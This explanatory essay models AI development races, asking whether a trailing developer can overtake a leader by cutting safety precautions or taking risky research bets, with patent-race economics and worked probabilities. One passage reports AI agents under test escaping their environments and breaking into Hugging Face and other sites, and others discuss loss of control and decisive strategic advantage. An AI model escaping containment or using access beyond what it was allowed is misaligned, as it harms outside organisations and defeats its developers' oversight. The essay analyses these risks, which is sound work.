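# When a trailing AI developer can leapfrog a leader by accepting more risk

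## The question and two kinds of risk

Suppose two companies are trying to build an AI system that can take over the research behind its successors. The leader has twice the other's computing power and is three months ahead. The trailing company decides to accept risks that the leader refuses. It skips some safety tests and puts much of its research budget into an idea that will probably fail. Can it build the system first?

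Economists have modelled contests like this since the late 1970s, mostly as races for a patent. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, trace the study of overtaking in such races to 1983. An AI company that wants to slow down needs to know whether a less careful rival can pass it. This question became pressing in July 2026, when 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). According to the statement, the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and each is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

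The *leader* is the developer closest to the goal, and a *laggard* is a developer behind it. The *lead*, or margin, is the number of months between them. If the lead is three months, the laggard can do today what the leader could do three months ago. A laggard's *resource deficit* is the ratio of the leader's compute, money or skilled people to the laggard's, so the company in the example has a deficit of two to one. *Leapfrogging* means passing the leader, not just catching up.

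*Compute* means the specialised chips that developers use to build and run AI, along with the data centres and electricity that support them. Developers split it between serving customers, making models more capable and making them safer, so using more for one leaves less for the others. In *training*, a developer adjusts a model's internal numbers, using large amounts of data and graded attempts at tasks, until the model performs well. The compute used to train AI models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, according to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). A *frontier model* is one of the most capable models at a given time.

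*Self-improving AI* does a growing share of the research that produces its successors. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described the extreme case, in which a machine that could design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, counts both a system that improves its own files and one that builds a new system as self-improving. Self-improvement comes in degrees. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes a range from AI-written code for filtering data to models that build their successors without human involvement, in a passage that Lifland (2026) quotes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. AI has not yet reached full automation, but Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that AI's part in building the next generation had sped up progress drastically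 since about the summer of that year.

### Catching up and passing

A trailing developer can learn from the leader by reading its papers, hiring its staff, training a model on the outputs of the leader's model (distillation), or stealing from it. None of these methods lets it overtake the leader, because once it has caught up, there is nothing left to copy.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models the laggard's progress with a simple equation. The laggard advances by *a* each month through its own research, and copying closes a fixed fraction *δ* of the capability gap *G*, so its total monthly progress is *a* + *δG*. If the leader halts when the gap is *G*₀, the laggard draws level after (1/*δ*) × ln(1 + *δG*₀/*a*) months. Copying accounts for most of the laggard's progress while the gap is wide, but its contribution falls to zero as the gap closes, leaving only *a*. In Gan's illustrative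 scenario, the laggard is six months behind and gets 81 percent of its early progress from copying, yet it needs twelve months to draw level with a leader that has stopped completely.

Passing a leader that keeps moving is harder. In the constant-speed version of the model, the laggard overtakes only if its research is faster than the leader's. Otherwise the gap may shrink but never closes. At equal capability, the laggard in the scenario does research at about 13 percent of the leader's full speed. The leader could therefore cut research from 50 percent of its compute to just under 1 percent and stay ahead.

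These figures are uncertain. Gan calculated the 81 percent from a twelve-month catch-up time, which comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than measuring it. With the same catch-up time, the simple formula gives 94 percent for a four-month lead and 58 percent for an eight-month lead. Resources also matter a great deal. A laggard six months behind but with as much compute as the leader would draw level in 4.4 months. The company in the opening example, with half the leader's compute, would take between 4.4 and twelve months, probably nearer 4.4. But the asymmetry does not depend on the exact numbers, because a laggard can draw level by copying but needs faster research of its own, or better luck, to pull ahead.

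### Safety cuts and high-variance projects

"Accepting more risk" can mean either of two decisions that have little to do with each other.

A *safety cut* means skipping or shortening a precaution to move faster, which raises the chance of disaster. Precautions take time and money. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists data curation, system testing, research into social effects and sometimes new technical work to make a system reliable. A careful developer must also be willing to delay a release or abandon a project. Some precautions consist only of delay. Amodei, for example, has proposed a *waiting period* of 60 to 90 days between finishing a much stronger model and using it to build the next one. Lifland estimates that such a rule would push back the full automation of AI research by about two months. A laggard that ignored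 the rule while the leader followed it might gain roughly that much time.

A *high-variance project* is a research project whose possible results are widely spread, whatever their average. Suppose four months of ordinary work would give both companies four months' worth of progress, leaving the laggard still three months behind. If the laggard spends that time on an untried training method instead, it has an 80 percent chance of making one month's worth of progress and a 20 percent chance of making nine. The average is only 2.6 months, so a company with no rivals would turn the method down. But it raises the laggard's chance of finishing ahead from zero to 20 percent. If the method fails, the company has wasted time and chips, but this need not harm anyone else.

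A safety cut usually makes a developer modestly faster and risks a disaster that may never happen. A long-shot research bet usually leaves the developer further behind. The leader can match a safety cut as soon as it learns of it, but it cannot match a discovery that it has not made. Some decisions involve both kinds of risk. For example, a developer that lets an AI system redesign its own training with little human review saves the reviewers' time, but it cannot predict how good the result will be and may not be able to control it.

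### Who bears the loss

A failed training run hurts the developer that paid for it, and bankruptcy mostly hurts the owners, lenders and staff. *Shared risk* also falls on rivals and outsiders. The shared risk that most worries AI researchers is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developer's intentions and the developer cannot stop it.

One accident can do both kinds of damage. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, lists other places they reached, including a German software wiki and a non-public Medicare statistics portal, and notes that OpenAI has warned more than 100 organisations. OpenAI lost time too. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face breach had forced the company to pause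 model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Parrack estimates the time lost to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release at weeks to months. A trailing developer that hopes to gain a month by cutting safety work has to weigh that gain against the risk of a similar delay.

A developer has every reason to weigh a loss that it will bear in full, although people who are behind may gamble anyway. In a laboratory race described in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), exploratory analysis linked falling behind to more unsafe choices, even though each player bore their own risk. When the risk is shared, the developer has too little incentive to prevent harm. Askell and colleagues use the example of faulty car brakes, which endanger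 pedestrians as well as the car's buyers. Unless liability or regulation makes the manufacturer pay for harm to pedestrians, it will spend too little on protecting them.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, applies the same reasoning to three competing AI developers, where a catastrophe at any one of them wipes out what all three have at stake. Suppose one developer speeds up and adds a percentage point to the chance of catastrophe. It considers only its own expected loss, which is one percent of its stake. Each of its two rivals also expects to lose one percent, so if the stakes are equal, the developer has counted a third of the industry's expected loss and none of the loss to everybody else. Yet it gets the whole benefit of arriving sooner. The imbalance may be even greater for a laggard, because a company that expects to lose the race has less of its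 own to protect.

In Gan's calibration, the three racing developers take 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering to AI that surpasses top human experts in nearly all mental work (the *takeoff period*). Under a common rule that served their joint interest, they would take 69 months. Shared risk is only part of the reason they go faster. The contest for first place explains about 65 percent of the extra danger if racing at full speed carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, and 44 percent if that chance is 25 percent. These percentages only illustrate the mechanism, because Gan chose the strength of the contest to make the model reproduce an assumed racing speed.

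Economists also disagree about whether a laggard endangers anyone while it is still behind. Fudenberg and Koh let the danger depend only on the most advanced firm's technology, so a laggard adds no danger until it takes the lead. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan gives each developer its own *hazard rate*, the chance per month of a disaster given that none has happened yet, and assumes that the laggard accumulates safety knowledge at half the leader's rate. Events in 2026 fit separate hazard rates better. Amodei notes that incidents like OpenAI's, though less severe, happened across the industry, which suggests that a developer can cause harm while it is behind.

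### Whether first place is decisive

In ordinary markets, the second firm to enter often does well. According to Askell and colleagues, a pioneer can patent its work, keep secrets, make it costly for customers to switch, and secure scarce hardware and talent, while a latecomer gets part of its research free and knows more about the market and the regulators. Some scholars argue that the latecomer's advantages often outweigh the pioneer's. Many technology races also have no finish line, and firms keep trying to stay ahead.

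Self-improving AI might make a lead permanent. If the leader's AI speeds up the leader's research, the lead can widen without extra effort. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the resulting belief that whoever automates AI research first, even by a small margin, can build an advantage that nobody can overcome. In Gan's scenario, progress accelerates so sharply that the leader is only halfway through the range of capability after 15 of the 18 months. A laggard on the same path three months behind would therefore be only halfway when the leader finished. At the extreme, the winner would hold a *decisive strategic advantage*, enough superiority to dominate the world. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) calls fully automated AI research "a powerful lure for states seeking to overtake their rivals".

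Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that coming first would bring so much. Domination might require a lead of many steps, and they see several obstacles to gaining one. Extra compute and data may bring diminishing returns, which would make the frontier harder to advance than to reach. Rivals can distil the leader's models, and states can steal them. AI companies are at about level two or three on a five-level scale of security, where level five means holding off the best-resourced states. A state that thinks it is losing might also sabotage the leader's data centres. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add the political scientist James Fearon's argument that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even from superintelligent AI. They still think the mere possibility of domination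 could set off an arms race.

Much of the disagreement is about whether each improvement in AI makes the next one easier or harder to find, which is still unsettled. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that better algorithms might escape the diminishing returns, and that large leads could then open quickly. The answer affects how much a laggard loses if a gamble fails. If the winner takes everything, finishing three months late is no better than finishing three years late, so the laggard gives up little by trying a long shot. If second place is worth having, the laggard could lose it by gambling.

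Passing the leader for a while also doesn't guarantee reaching the goal first. In one of Gan's cases, the laggard overtakes the leader during a 36-month pause by the leader. The leader still finishes first, in month 39.6, because the laggard has nobody to copy once it is in front and must rely on its own slower research.

### What the answer depends on

The laggard starts behind and also works more slowly because it has fewer resources. A three-month lead is realistic, since Parrack puts the American lead over China in AI research at a few months. Parrack also estimates that 3.5 times the compute makes research about 1.9 times as fast, because research divides imperfectly among more machines. That is close to a *research elasticity* of one half, meaning that one percent more research compute speeds up research by half a percent. By the same rule, a leader with twice the laggard's compute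 works about 1.4 times as fast. If the leader is twelve months from the goal, the laggard has fifteen months of work left, measured at the leader's speed. It works at 71 percent of that speed, so it finishes in about 21 months and must make up roughly nine months to catch the leader. This estimate leaves out both copying and self-improvement.

The next quantity is how much time the laggard saves, or how much its odds improve, by taking more risk. To tie with the leader, it must work almost 1.8 times as fast as it otherwise would. Cutting safety work to save two months is far from enough, but a long shot could be enough if it has a reasonable chance of saving nine months or more.

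The last is the leader's response, which may be to drop precautions of its own. Askell and colleagues cite research on races without a finishing line, in which a larger lead gives the front-runner less reason to trade safety for speed. A laggard that closes in may therefore push the leader into the same cuts. Or the leader may choose to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh recount that in January 2026 Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, both said they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission, but he also insists that authoritarian states must not build AI first. If the leader in the example spent its three-month lead on safety and finished in fifteen months, the laggard would still have to work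 about 1.4 times as fast as its resources allow.

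## Patent races: when a laggard keeps trying and when it gives up

The estimate that the trailing company needs 21 months and the leader 12 is based on a known amount of research. Research is less predictable, so a slower developer sometimes finishes first without taking extra risk. How often this happens depends on how luck affects the research and on whether the laggard keeps working, because a company that expects to lose may stop spending. Economists have studied both factors with models of *patent races*, in which several firms look for the same invention. The first to find it gets a patent, and the others get little or nothing.

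### Races without memory

The earliest influential models are in Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), and Lee and Wilde (1980). In all three, firms search for a single discovery, and a firm's effort sets its hazard rate, here the chance per month that it makes the discovery. The hazard rate stays constant as long as effort does, so a firm that has searched for three years is no more likely to succeed next month than one that began yesterday and works equally hard.

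Vickers's doctoral thesis, *Patent Races and Market Structure* (1985), sets out these models and shows why past work gives no advantage in them. The chance that *z* units of knowledge are too few to make the discovery is e^(−*z*). Suppose a firm already has *u* units and has not succeeded. The chance that *z* more units will also be too few is e^(−(*u*+*z*)) divided by e^(−*u*), which is again e^(−*z*). Because *u* cancels out, the race starts afresh at every moment, and economists call such a race *memoryless*.

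In a memoryless race, past work brings no firm closer to the goal, so the "leader" is the faster firm. If the leader works *k* times as fast as the laggard, it is *k* times as likely to make the discovery in any short interval. The laggard therefore wins with probability 1/(1 + *k*), or one race in three against a leader twice as fast.

The laggard also has no reason to quit. In Lee and Wilde's version, firms pay for research as they go, until one succeeds. Leaving aside any entry fee, a firm's expected profit is (*xV* − *c*)/(*r* + *X*), where *x* is its own hazard rate, *V* the value of the prize, *c* its running cost, *r* the interest rate and *X* the sum of all firms' hazard rates. A faster rival increases *X*, which reduces the expected profit but cannot make it negative. If research was worth starting, it stays worth doing until the race ends. In the other two models, firms pay the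 whole cost at the outset, so giving up later would save them nothing.

Vickers points out that these are not really models of races, because past effort has no effect in them. They would describe AI development only if everyone were a single idea away from the goal and no amount of earlier work brought anyone closer to finding it. Secrecy would then make no difference, because developers would have no progress to hide.

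### Adding stages

A more realistic race has several stages that each firm must complete in order. Suppose each stage is memoryless and the leader is always twice as fast. Whenever either firm completes a stage, the chance that it was the laggard is one in three, whatever happened before.

In a race to five stages, one firm must have won by the time the two have completed nine stages between them. Imagine that they always carry on to nine. The laggard wins the race if at least five of the nine are its own, and the binomial formula gives the probability:

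P = Σ C(9, *j*) × (1/3)^*j* × (2/3)^(9−*j*), for *j* from 5 to 9

= (2,016 + 672 + 144 + 18 + 1) / 19,683 = 2,851 / 19,683, or about 14 percent.

If the laggard starts one stage behind, it needs five more stages and the leader needs four, so the race lasts at most eight stages in total. The laggard's chance of winning falls to 577/6,561, or about 9 percent.

The leader in the opening example is weaker, since it works only 1.4 times as fast as the laggard. It would need four times the laggard's compute to work twice as fast. Its remaining twelve months can be treated as four stages of three months each, while the laggard has five stages left. On these assumptions the laggard wins about 20 percent of the time, although its average finishing time is nine months later than the leader's.

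| Race | Laggard's chance if the leader is 1.4 times as fast | Laggard's chance if the leader is twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| One stage | 41% | 33% |
| Five stages, level start | 30% | 14% |
| Five stages, leader has finished one | 20% | 9% |
| Twenty shorter stages, leader has finished four | 4% | under 1% |

The last two rows have the same head start and average speeds, and differ only in how much luck the research involves. With five stages, the leader has about one chance in twenty of spending more than nine months on a stage that should take three. With twenty stages, good and bad luck mostly cancel out. Nobody knows whether self-improving AI depends on a few uncertain breakthroughs, which would give a laggard a fair chance, or on many small improvements that come steadily as compute grows, which would give it very little chance.

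### How a small lead can end a race

The table covers only the case where the laggard keeps going. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) shows that a laggard may quit at once, even when its chance of winning is almost as good as the leader's.

In the paper's first model, a firm's hazard rate rises with its experience, and both firms gain experience at the same rate. Research loses money at first and pays only later. One firm working alone would expect a profit, but if both carried on to the end, each would expect a loss. If one firm starts a day before the other and both keep going, the early starter will be the first to gain enough experience to expect a profit even with a rival still in the race. From then on it would never quit, so the late starter would face a loss and leave. Both firms can foresee this, so the late starter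 drops out on the first day. The paper calls this *ε-preemption*, after the symbol mathematicians use for an arbitrarily small quantity.

Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, reach a similar result in a race without luck. Two firms take turns moving towards a finishing line, each seeing the other's last move before making its own. Each can cover only a certain distance in one move without spending more than the prize is worth. Suppose one firm is close enough to finish in one such move and the other is not. If the second firm moved closer, the first would finish on its next turn, so the second spends nothing. Repeating this reasoning for positions further from the line shows that the winner often behaves as if it had no rival.

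Vickers explains that in his model with Harris, a firm further from the finish line can make its rival give up if it values the prize more highly, is more patient or makes progress more cheaply. A trailing state-backed developer could therefore make a commercial leader give up if it wants the prize more. For the laggard in the opening example, however, lower efficiency would add to the disadvantage of being behind.

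Preemption depends on conditions that AI development meets only in part. If research is profitable even when both firms stay in to the end, the laggard has no reason to leave. AI developers can sell each model they make, so they don't have to wait for a single final prize. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model this with two AI firms whose profits at every moment depend on their own capability and their rival's. In the equilibria they focus on, a firm that is behind always develops at full speed. But development costs nothing in their model, so it cannot show when a laggard would run out of money or investors.

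A laggard may also give up in a race without a finishing line. Askell and colleagues cite research in which such races tend to produce one entrenched leader.

### Jumps and secrecy

Preemption also requires that the laggard has no way of overtaking in experience. Fudenberg and colleagues change this in two ways.

Their second model divides research into two stages, and luck determines when a firm completes the first. A firm with less experience may make the preliminary invention before its rival and take the lead in one jump. Its lead may then be so large that the rival quits. The chance of leapfrogging can keep a laggard in the race, although in some cases the laggard still drops out at the start.

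Leapfrogging is worth most to the laggard if it happens early. In one version of the model, the hazard rate in the first stage rises with experience. After a certain time, the old leader is so likely to complete the stage soon that it will stay in the race even if the laggard completes it first. From then on, the laggard can take the lead but cannot drive its rival out. Depending on costs and the size of the prize, the laggard may give up at that point.

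In the third model, a laggard's chance to catch up comes from secrecy rather than luck. In each period, a firm can advance one step, or two steps at more than twice the cost, and neither firm sees what the other did until the period ends. A laggard that trails by at least two steps gives up. One that trails by a single step sometimes takes two steps, hoping that the leader has taken only one. The leader sometimes takes two steps as well, because it cannot see what the laggard is doing.

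Suppose the prize is worth 100, a single step costs 4 and a double step, or sprint, costs 10. The leader is one step from the end and the laggard is two. If both reach the end together, the firm with more total progress wins, and a coin toss settles an exact tie. In equilibrium the leader sprints 80 percent of the time and the laggard drops out 88 percent of the time, so the laggard wins only about one race in eighty. If the steps cost 15 and 40 instead, the leader sprints much less often and the laggard wins one race in five. The laggard's expected profit is zero in both cases because a sprint costs exactly as much as it can expect to win by sprinting. Hidden progress makes leapfrogging possible, but how often it happens depends on how willing the leader is to pay for a sprint to protect its lead when it cannot see the laggard's progress.

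Faster information removes even this chance. When Fudenberg and colleagues halve the reporting delay, the laggard competes only if it is within half a step of the leader. As the delay shrinks towards zero, any lead makes the laggard quit. They add that a firm that is behind could expect a profit if the delay is long and the discovery itself is uncertain enough.

AI companies conceal part of their progress by developing models internally before releasing them. In Fudenberg and Koh's analysis, a longer delay before release lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes an agreement to slow down harder to sustain. A laggard trying to overtake the leader would benefit from the delay in the same way.

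The benefit of secrecy is limited, because a hidden effort must still be fast enough to close the gap. Suppose rivals learn of each other's internal progress after three months. To catch up in that time, the laggard in the opening example would have to do in three months what the leader does in six. It would have to work at twice the leader's speed and about 2.8 times its own current speed. Extra effort could hardly achieve this, but an unexpected research success might. Secrecy can even hurt a laggard by preventing it from copying the leader's work.

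In *Preemption Games with Private Information*, Hopenhayn and Squintani model firms whose progress is secret and arrives at random moments. They find that stronger patent rights need not make firms disclose more, so firms may have reasons to stay silent even when the law protects what they reveal.

### Who works harder

A laggard can slow down without quitting. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) models two firms that adjust their efforts during a race in which luck plays a part. The leader works harder than the follower, and effort rises as the gap narrows. Vickers describes a version similar to a tug-of-war, where the first firm to get a set number of stages ahead wins the prize. In that version, both firms cut their efforts sharply once one has a lead. The follower never stops completely, but the leader is very likely to win.

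In *Dynamic R&D Competition*, Grossman and Shapiro (1985) model a race with two equally difficult stages. Once the leader has completed the first stage, its next success wins the whole prize, while the laggard's next success brings only a tie, so the leader has more to gain from working fast. If the laggard catches up, both speed up, because each is now one stage from the prize and has an equally close rival. A laggard is most likely to quit when the prize is small or the fixed costs of staying in the race are large.

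If the cost of research rises with the square of its speed, fixed costs are negligible and the future is not discounted, Grossman and Shapiro's equations imply that a leader one stage ahead works 1.5 times as fast as an equally able laggard. The laggard then wins 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent if both worked equally fast. Discouragement therefore lowers the laggard's chance by five percentage points in this case, much less than the head start itself, which lowers it from 50 percent to 25. If the laggard draws level, it works about 2.7 times as fast as before, and the former leader about 1.8 times as fast.

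These results allow for jumps, since each stage ends at a random moment, but they assume that each firm sees immediately when the other completes a stage. Grossman and Shapiro acknowledge that delays would be more realistic but leave them out because the analysis becomes too complex. Secrecy would probably weaken the discouragement, because a laggard that does not know it has fallen behind has no reason to slow down. The leader also has no reason to speed up if it does not know its rival has caught up. In the worked case, if the laggard drew level secretly and the leader kept its old pace, the laggard would win 60 percent of the time from there instead of 50. A leader that suspected this would speed up and remove some of that advantage. *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices* (1987) also finds that the leader invests more, and that the follower is more likely to choose a riskier line of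 research.

Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, reaches the opposite conclusion, that the laggard often works harder than the leader. In the model, a firm's hazard rate is *λu* + *γz*^*ψ*, where *u* is its current effort, *z* is its stock of knowledge, and *λ* and *γ* set the weight of each. Because the two terms are added, old knowledge can produce the discovery even if current effort stops. A firm with a large stock can therefore save money by easing off, while a firm with a small stock has to keep working. Knowledge also goes out of date, and the leader loses more of it because its stock is larger.

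In one simulation, the leader starts with 1.5 times the knowledge level at which both firms would eventually settle, and the laggard starts with none. The laggard outspends the leader throughout, and the gap narrows. The laggard would have a 14 percent chance of winning if the race ended almost at once, but its chance over the whole race is 28 percent. The leader can spend less because doing so reduces its advantage only slightly.

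Secrecy should not change this result much, because the leader eases off mainly in response to its own knowledge, which it can observe even when rivals hide theirs. Jumps are a bigger problem for it, because knowledge in the model builds up smoothly and only the final discovery depends on luck. The leader also does not always relax. Doraszelski finds that a firm with enough knowledge may respond to a rival's progress by working harder, other things being equal. He gives the example of the public Human Genome Project, which moved its target date from 2005 to 2003 after Celera Genomics challenged it in 1998. He also cites studies of computer and disk-drive makers, which found that firms behind the frontier try to catch up.

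The result depends heavily on how knowledge affects the hazard rate. If *ψ* is greater than one, each addition to knowledge raises the hazard rate by more than the last. Doraszelski solved the model for hundreds of combinations of settings with *ψ* equal to two, and the laggard outspent the leader at every possible gap in only 13 percent of them. More often, the laggard worked less hard until it had built up enough knowledge of its own. He also expects that if knowledge multiplied the effect of current effort, the leader would have more reason to keep working.

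Self-improving AI fits that last description better than the additive one, since a developer's existing models do part of its current research. The two firms in Doraszelski's model differ only in what they know at the start, so the laggard can outspend the leader whenever this is worthwhile. But an AI company with half the leader's compute can do so only if the leader leaves much of its own compute unused or assigns it to other work.

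## Choosing riskier research when behind

A laggard with half the leader's compute can rarely win by working harder, but it can choose a high-variance project instead.

### Why spread helps the firm behind

Suppose two companies' progress by some deadline follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, and whichever has made more progress wins everything. The *spread* of a result is its standard deviation, and about two-thirds of results fall within one standard deviation of the average. The laggard's average is 1 unit below the leader's, and both spreads are 0.5. If the two results are independent, the laggard's result minus the leader's is also normal, with an average of −1 and a spread of √(0.5² + 0.5²), or about 0.71. The laggard wins if this difference is above zero. Zero is 1.41 standard deviations above the average, so the laggard wins about 8 percent of the time.

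If the laggard switches to a project with the same average but a spread of 2, the spread of the difference grows to √(2² + 0.5²), or about 2.06. Zero is then only 0.49 standard deviations above the average difference, so the laggard wins about 31 percent of the time. If the riskier project also lowers the laggard's average by 0.5, it still wins about 23 percent of the time. The switch improves its chance of winning as long as it lowers its average progress by less than about 1.9 units.

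The same change would hurt the leader. If it moved to a spread of 2 while the laggard stayed at 0.5, its chance of winning would fall from 92 percent to 69 percent. A wider spread makes both very good and very bad results more likely. Finishing further behind does no extra harm to a company that was going to lose anyway, just as a larger lead doesn't help one that was going to win.

How much risk is worth taking depends on the size of the gap and the time left. *Scoring Strategies for the Underdog* (2011) works this out for an American football team with three plays to choose from. A run gains 3 yards and succeeds 90 percent of the time, a short pass gains 10 yards and succeeds 25 percent of the time, and a long "Hail Mary" pass gains 50 yards and succeeds 2 percent of the time. The average gains are 2.7, 2.5 and 1 yard. The team should run if it needs less than about 2.8 yards per remaining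 play, throw short passes if it needs between 2.8 and 4.9, and throw long if it needs more. With ten plays left, the chances of covering the distance are:

| Yards needed | Runs only | Short passes only | Long passes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99% | 76% | 18% |
| 40 | 0% | 22% | 18% |
| 50 | 0% | 8% | 18% |

The long pass gains less than half as much as the short pass on average, but it more than doubles the team's chance of success when it needs 50 yards. When the team needs only 40, the long pass is still the worse choice. A trailing developer that can catch up with a moderately risky project therefore has no reason to try a much riskier one.

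### The one-half limit

A gamble with normally distributed results cannot give the laggard a better-than-even chance of winning, however wide the spread. A normal distribution is symmetric, so half the time the difference between the two results falls below its average of −1, and the laggard loses. It also loses when the difference falls between −1 and 0, so its chance of winning stays below one half. Even with a spread of 10, it wins only 46 percent of the time. The same limit applies to any symmetric distribution centred on a loss for the laggard.

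Real projects cannot get close to this limit. Let one unit be nine months, which is about how much time the laggard in the opening example has to make up. To win 31 percent of the time, the laggard would need a project with an average length of 21 months and a spread of 18. A bell curve with those values gives a 12 percent chance that the project finishes before it starts, which is impossible. A realistic long shot has a lopsided distribution, with a small chance of saving a great deal of time and a large chance of wasting some.

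The one-half limit does not apply to lopsided gambles. Suppose a gamble either closes a gap *m* or loses a further *B*, and succeeds with probability *p*. The gamble is fair, meaning that it neither gains nor loses on average, if

*p* × *m* = (1 − *p*) × *B*, which gives *p* = *B*/(*B* + *m*).

If the possible loss equals the gap, the chance of closing the gap is one half. The chance rises to 90 percent if the possible loss is nine times the gap, and to 99 percent if it is 99 times the gap. No fair gamble with losses limited to *B* gives a better chance. A laggard can therefore make catching up almost certain by accepting a small chance of a very large loss.

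The untried training method in the earlier example has the opposite pattern of gains and losses. Compared with ordinary work, it either gains five months or loses three. A gamble with those results would break even on average if it succeeded 3/(3 + 5) of the time, or 37.5 percent. The training method succeeds only 20 percent of the time, so it is 1.4 months worse than ordinary work on average.

When a research project fails, the company mostly loses the time and money it put in, so projects seldom carry a small chance of a very large loss. In a fair gamble, a laggard with a 90 percent chance of making up nine months must accept a 10 percent chance of losing 81. It could build such a gamble from smaller ones if it had enough time. Suppose the laggard is one month behind, and each project gains or loses a month against the leader with equal chance. If the laggard stops gambling once it draws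 level and gives up only after falling nine more months behind, it draws level 90 percent of the time. But this takes nine projects on average, and the leader may finish first.

Cutting safety measures is closer to the kind of risk that could let a trailing developer overtake the leader, but the two months it might gain by ignoring a waiting period would help only if it was already close behind.

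### When others bear part of the loss

When a disaster can hurt other people, *B* includes losses that the developer does not count. Let *m* and *B* now be amounts of money, and let *s* be the share of *B* that the developer bears. The developer will take the gamble if the chance of success is above *sB*/(*sB* + *m*).

Suppose catching up is worth $1 billion to the laggard and a disaster would cost $99 billion in total. A laggard that bore the whole cost would take the gamble only if the chance of disaster was below 1 percent. It would accept a chance of up to 2.9 percent if it bore a third of the cost, and up to 9.2 percent if it bore a tenth. Gan uses the term "hazard externality" for the part of the cost that a developer leaves out of its calculation.

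Bankruptcy has a similar effect. A company worth $5 billion cannot lose more than $5 billion, so its owners would accept a 17 percent chance of the same disaster, even if the company were legally liable for all the harm it caused. The same problem arises between countries. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) cites a long line of research in which competition and harm to outsiders together increase risk-taking, and warns that states in intense security competition may deploy a technology before they learn to use it safely.

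### Who gambles and when

The calculations so far cover a single decision, but a race involves many, and both firms can change course as the gap changes. In *R&D Competition When Firms Choose Variance*, Cabral (2003) models a race without a fixed end in which two firms repeatedly choose between a low-variance and a high-variance way of making progress. Under certain conditions, the leader chooses the low-variance option and the laggard chooses the high-variance one.

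*Go for broke or play it safe?* (Anderson and Cabral, 2007) studies a continuous version, in which the firms earn money throughout, at a rate that depends on who is ahead and by how far. Their choices affect how widely the gap between them varies, but not its average movement. If the firms care a good deal about future earnings, each plays it safe when far enough ahead and takes risks when far enough behind. Earnings in the model have a floor, which leaves a firm far behind with little to lose, and a ceiling, which leaves a firm far ahead with little to gain.

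Anderson and Cabral also give a condition under which both firms take risks while the race is close, and one of them soon gets well ahead. Risky research is therefore not always a sign of being behind. Two evenly matched AI developers might both take risks until one has a lead worth protecting.

Unlike that model, *Hail Mary Pass* (Liu, 2023) lets a firm quit or choose a project that is worse on average. Two equally able firms pay a running cost while they stay in the race. Each chooses between safe work, which moves it forward at a steady rate, and a risky project, which may be better or worse on average. Only the firm in front can make the final discovery, at a constant hazard rate.

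In equilibrium, the laggard always chooses the risky project while it stays in the race, however poor the project's average return. Under the model's assumptions, the gap would never change if both firms did safe work, so the laggard would be paying for research with no chance of winning. Its only sensible choices against a cautious leader are therefore to gamble or quit, and it quits once the gap is large enough.

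How far behind a laggard can be before it quits depends on the prize, the running cost and the spread of the risky project's results. Suppose the leader can expect to make the discovery in twelve months and its expected winnings each month are four times its running cost, ignoring interest. If a month on the risky project produces the same average progress as a month of safe work, with a standard deviation of one month's progress, Liu's equations imply that the laggard stays in the race as long as it is less than about 3.5 months behind. Doubling the spread doubles this limit to about seven months. As the spread shrinks towards zero, so does the limit, and even a tiny lead makes the laggard quit, as in the ε-preemption result of Fudenberg and colleagues. A laggard with a promising but risky project may therefore stay in a race it would otherwise leave.

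The leader's choice depends on the risky project's average return. If the project is no better than safe work on average, the leader never takes it. If it is much better, both firms take it. If it is only slightly better, the leader takes it when the laggard is close to quitting. A success would then end the competition, and the leader is so far ahead that the laggard probably would not catch up if the project failed.

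A laggard may also gamble because ordinary research has become too expensive, regardless of how widely the gamble's outcomes vary. In *Two Ways to the Top*, ordinary research costs a firm more the further behind it is, while a "crazy" technology is less likely to succeed but costs the same at any distance. Once the gap is large enough, the laggard switches to the crazy technology. Either method puts the laggard in the lead after a single success. The assumption that ordinary research costs more for firms further behind is doubtful for AI, because copying makes ordinary catching up cheaper.

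### Copying the gamble

A leader can protect itself by making the same bet as its rival. Sailors do this in two-boat races, where the leading boat *covers* the other by taking the same course. A wind shift then helps or hurts both boats, so the gap stays about the same.

Cabral (2000), in *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect*, applies the idea to research. In the model, two firms with fixed budgets choose between two research paths in each period, and either path may move a firm forward by one step. The firms succeed or fail together if they take the same path, but their results are independent if they take different ones. In Cabral's example, two laboratories are looking for a better superconductor. If success depends on whether a particular ceramic works, laboratories that test the same ceramic will get the same result.

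Suppose each path succeeds half the time. If the firms choose the same path, the gap cannot change. If they choose different paths, it narrows by one step 25 percent of the time and widens by one step equally often. The leader wants to choose the same path as the laggard, and the laggard wants to choose a different one, so when they choose simultaneously, each picks a path at random.

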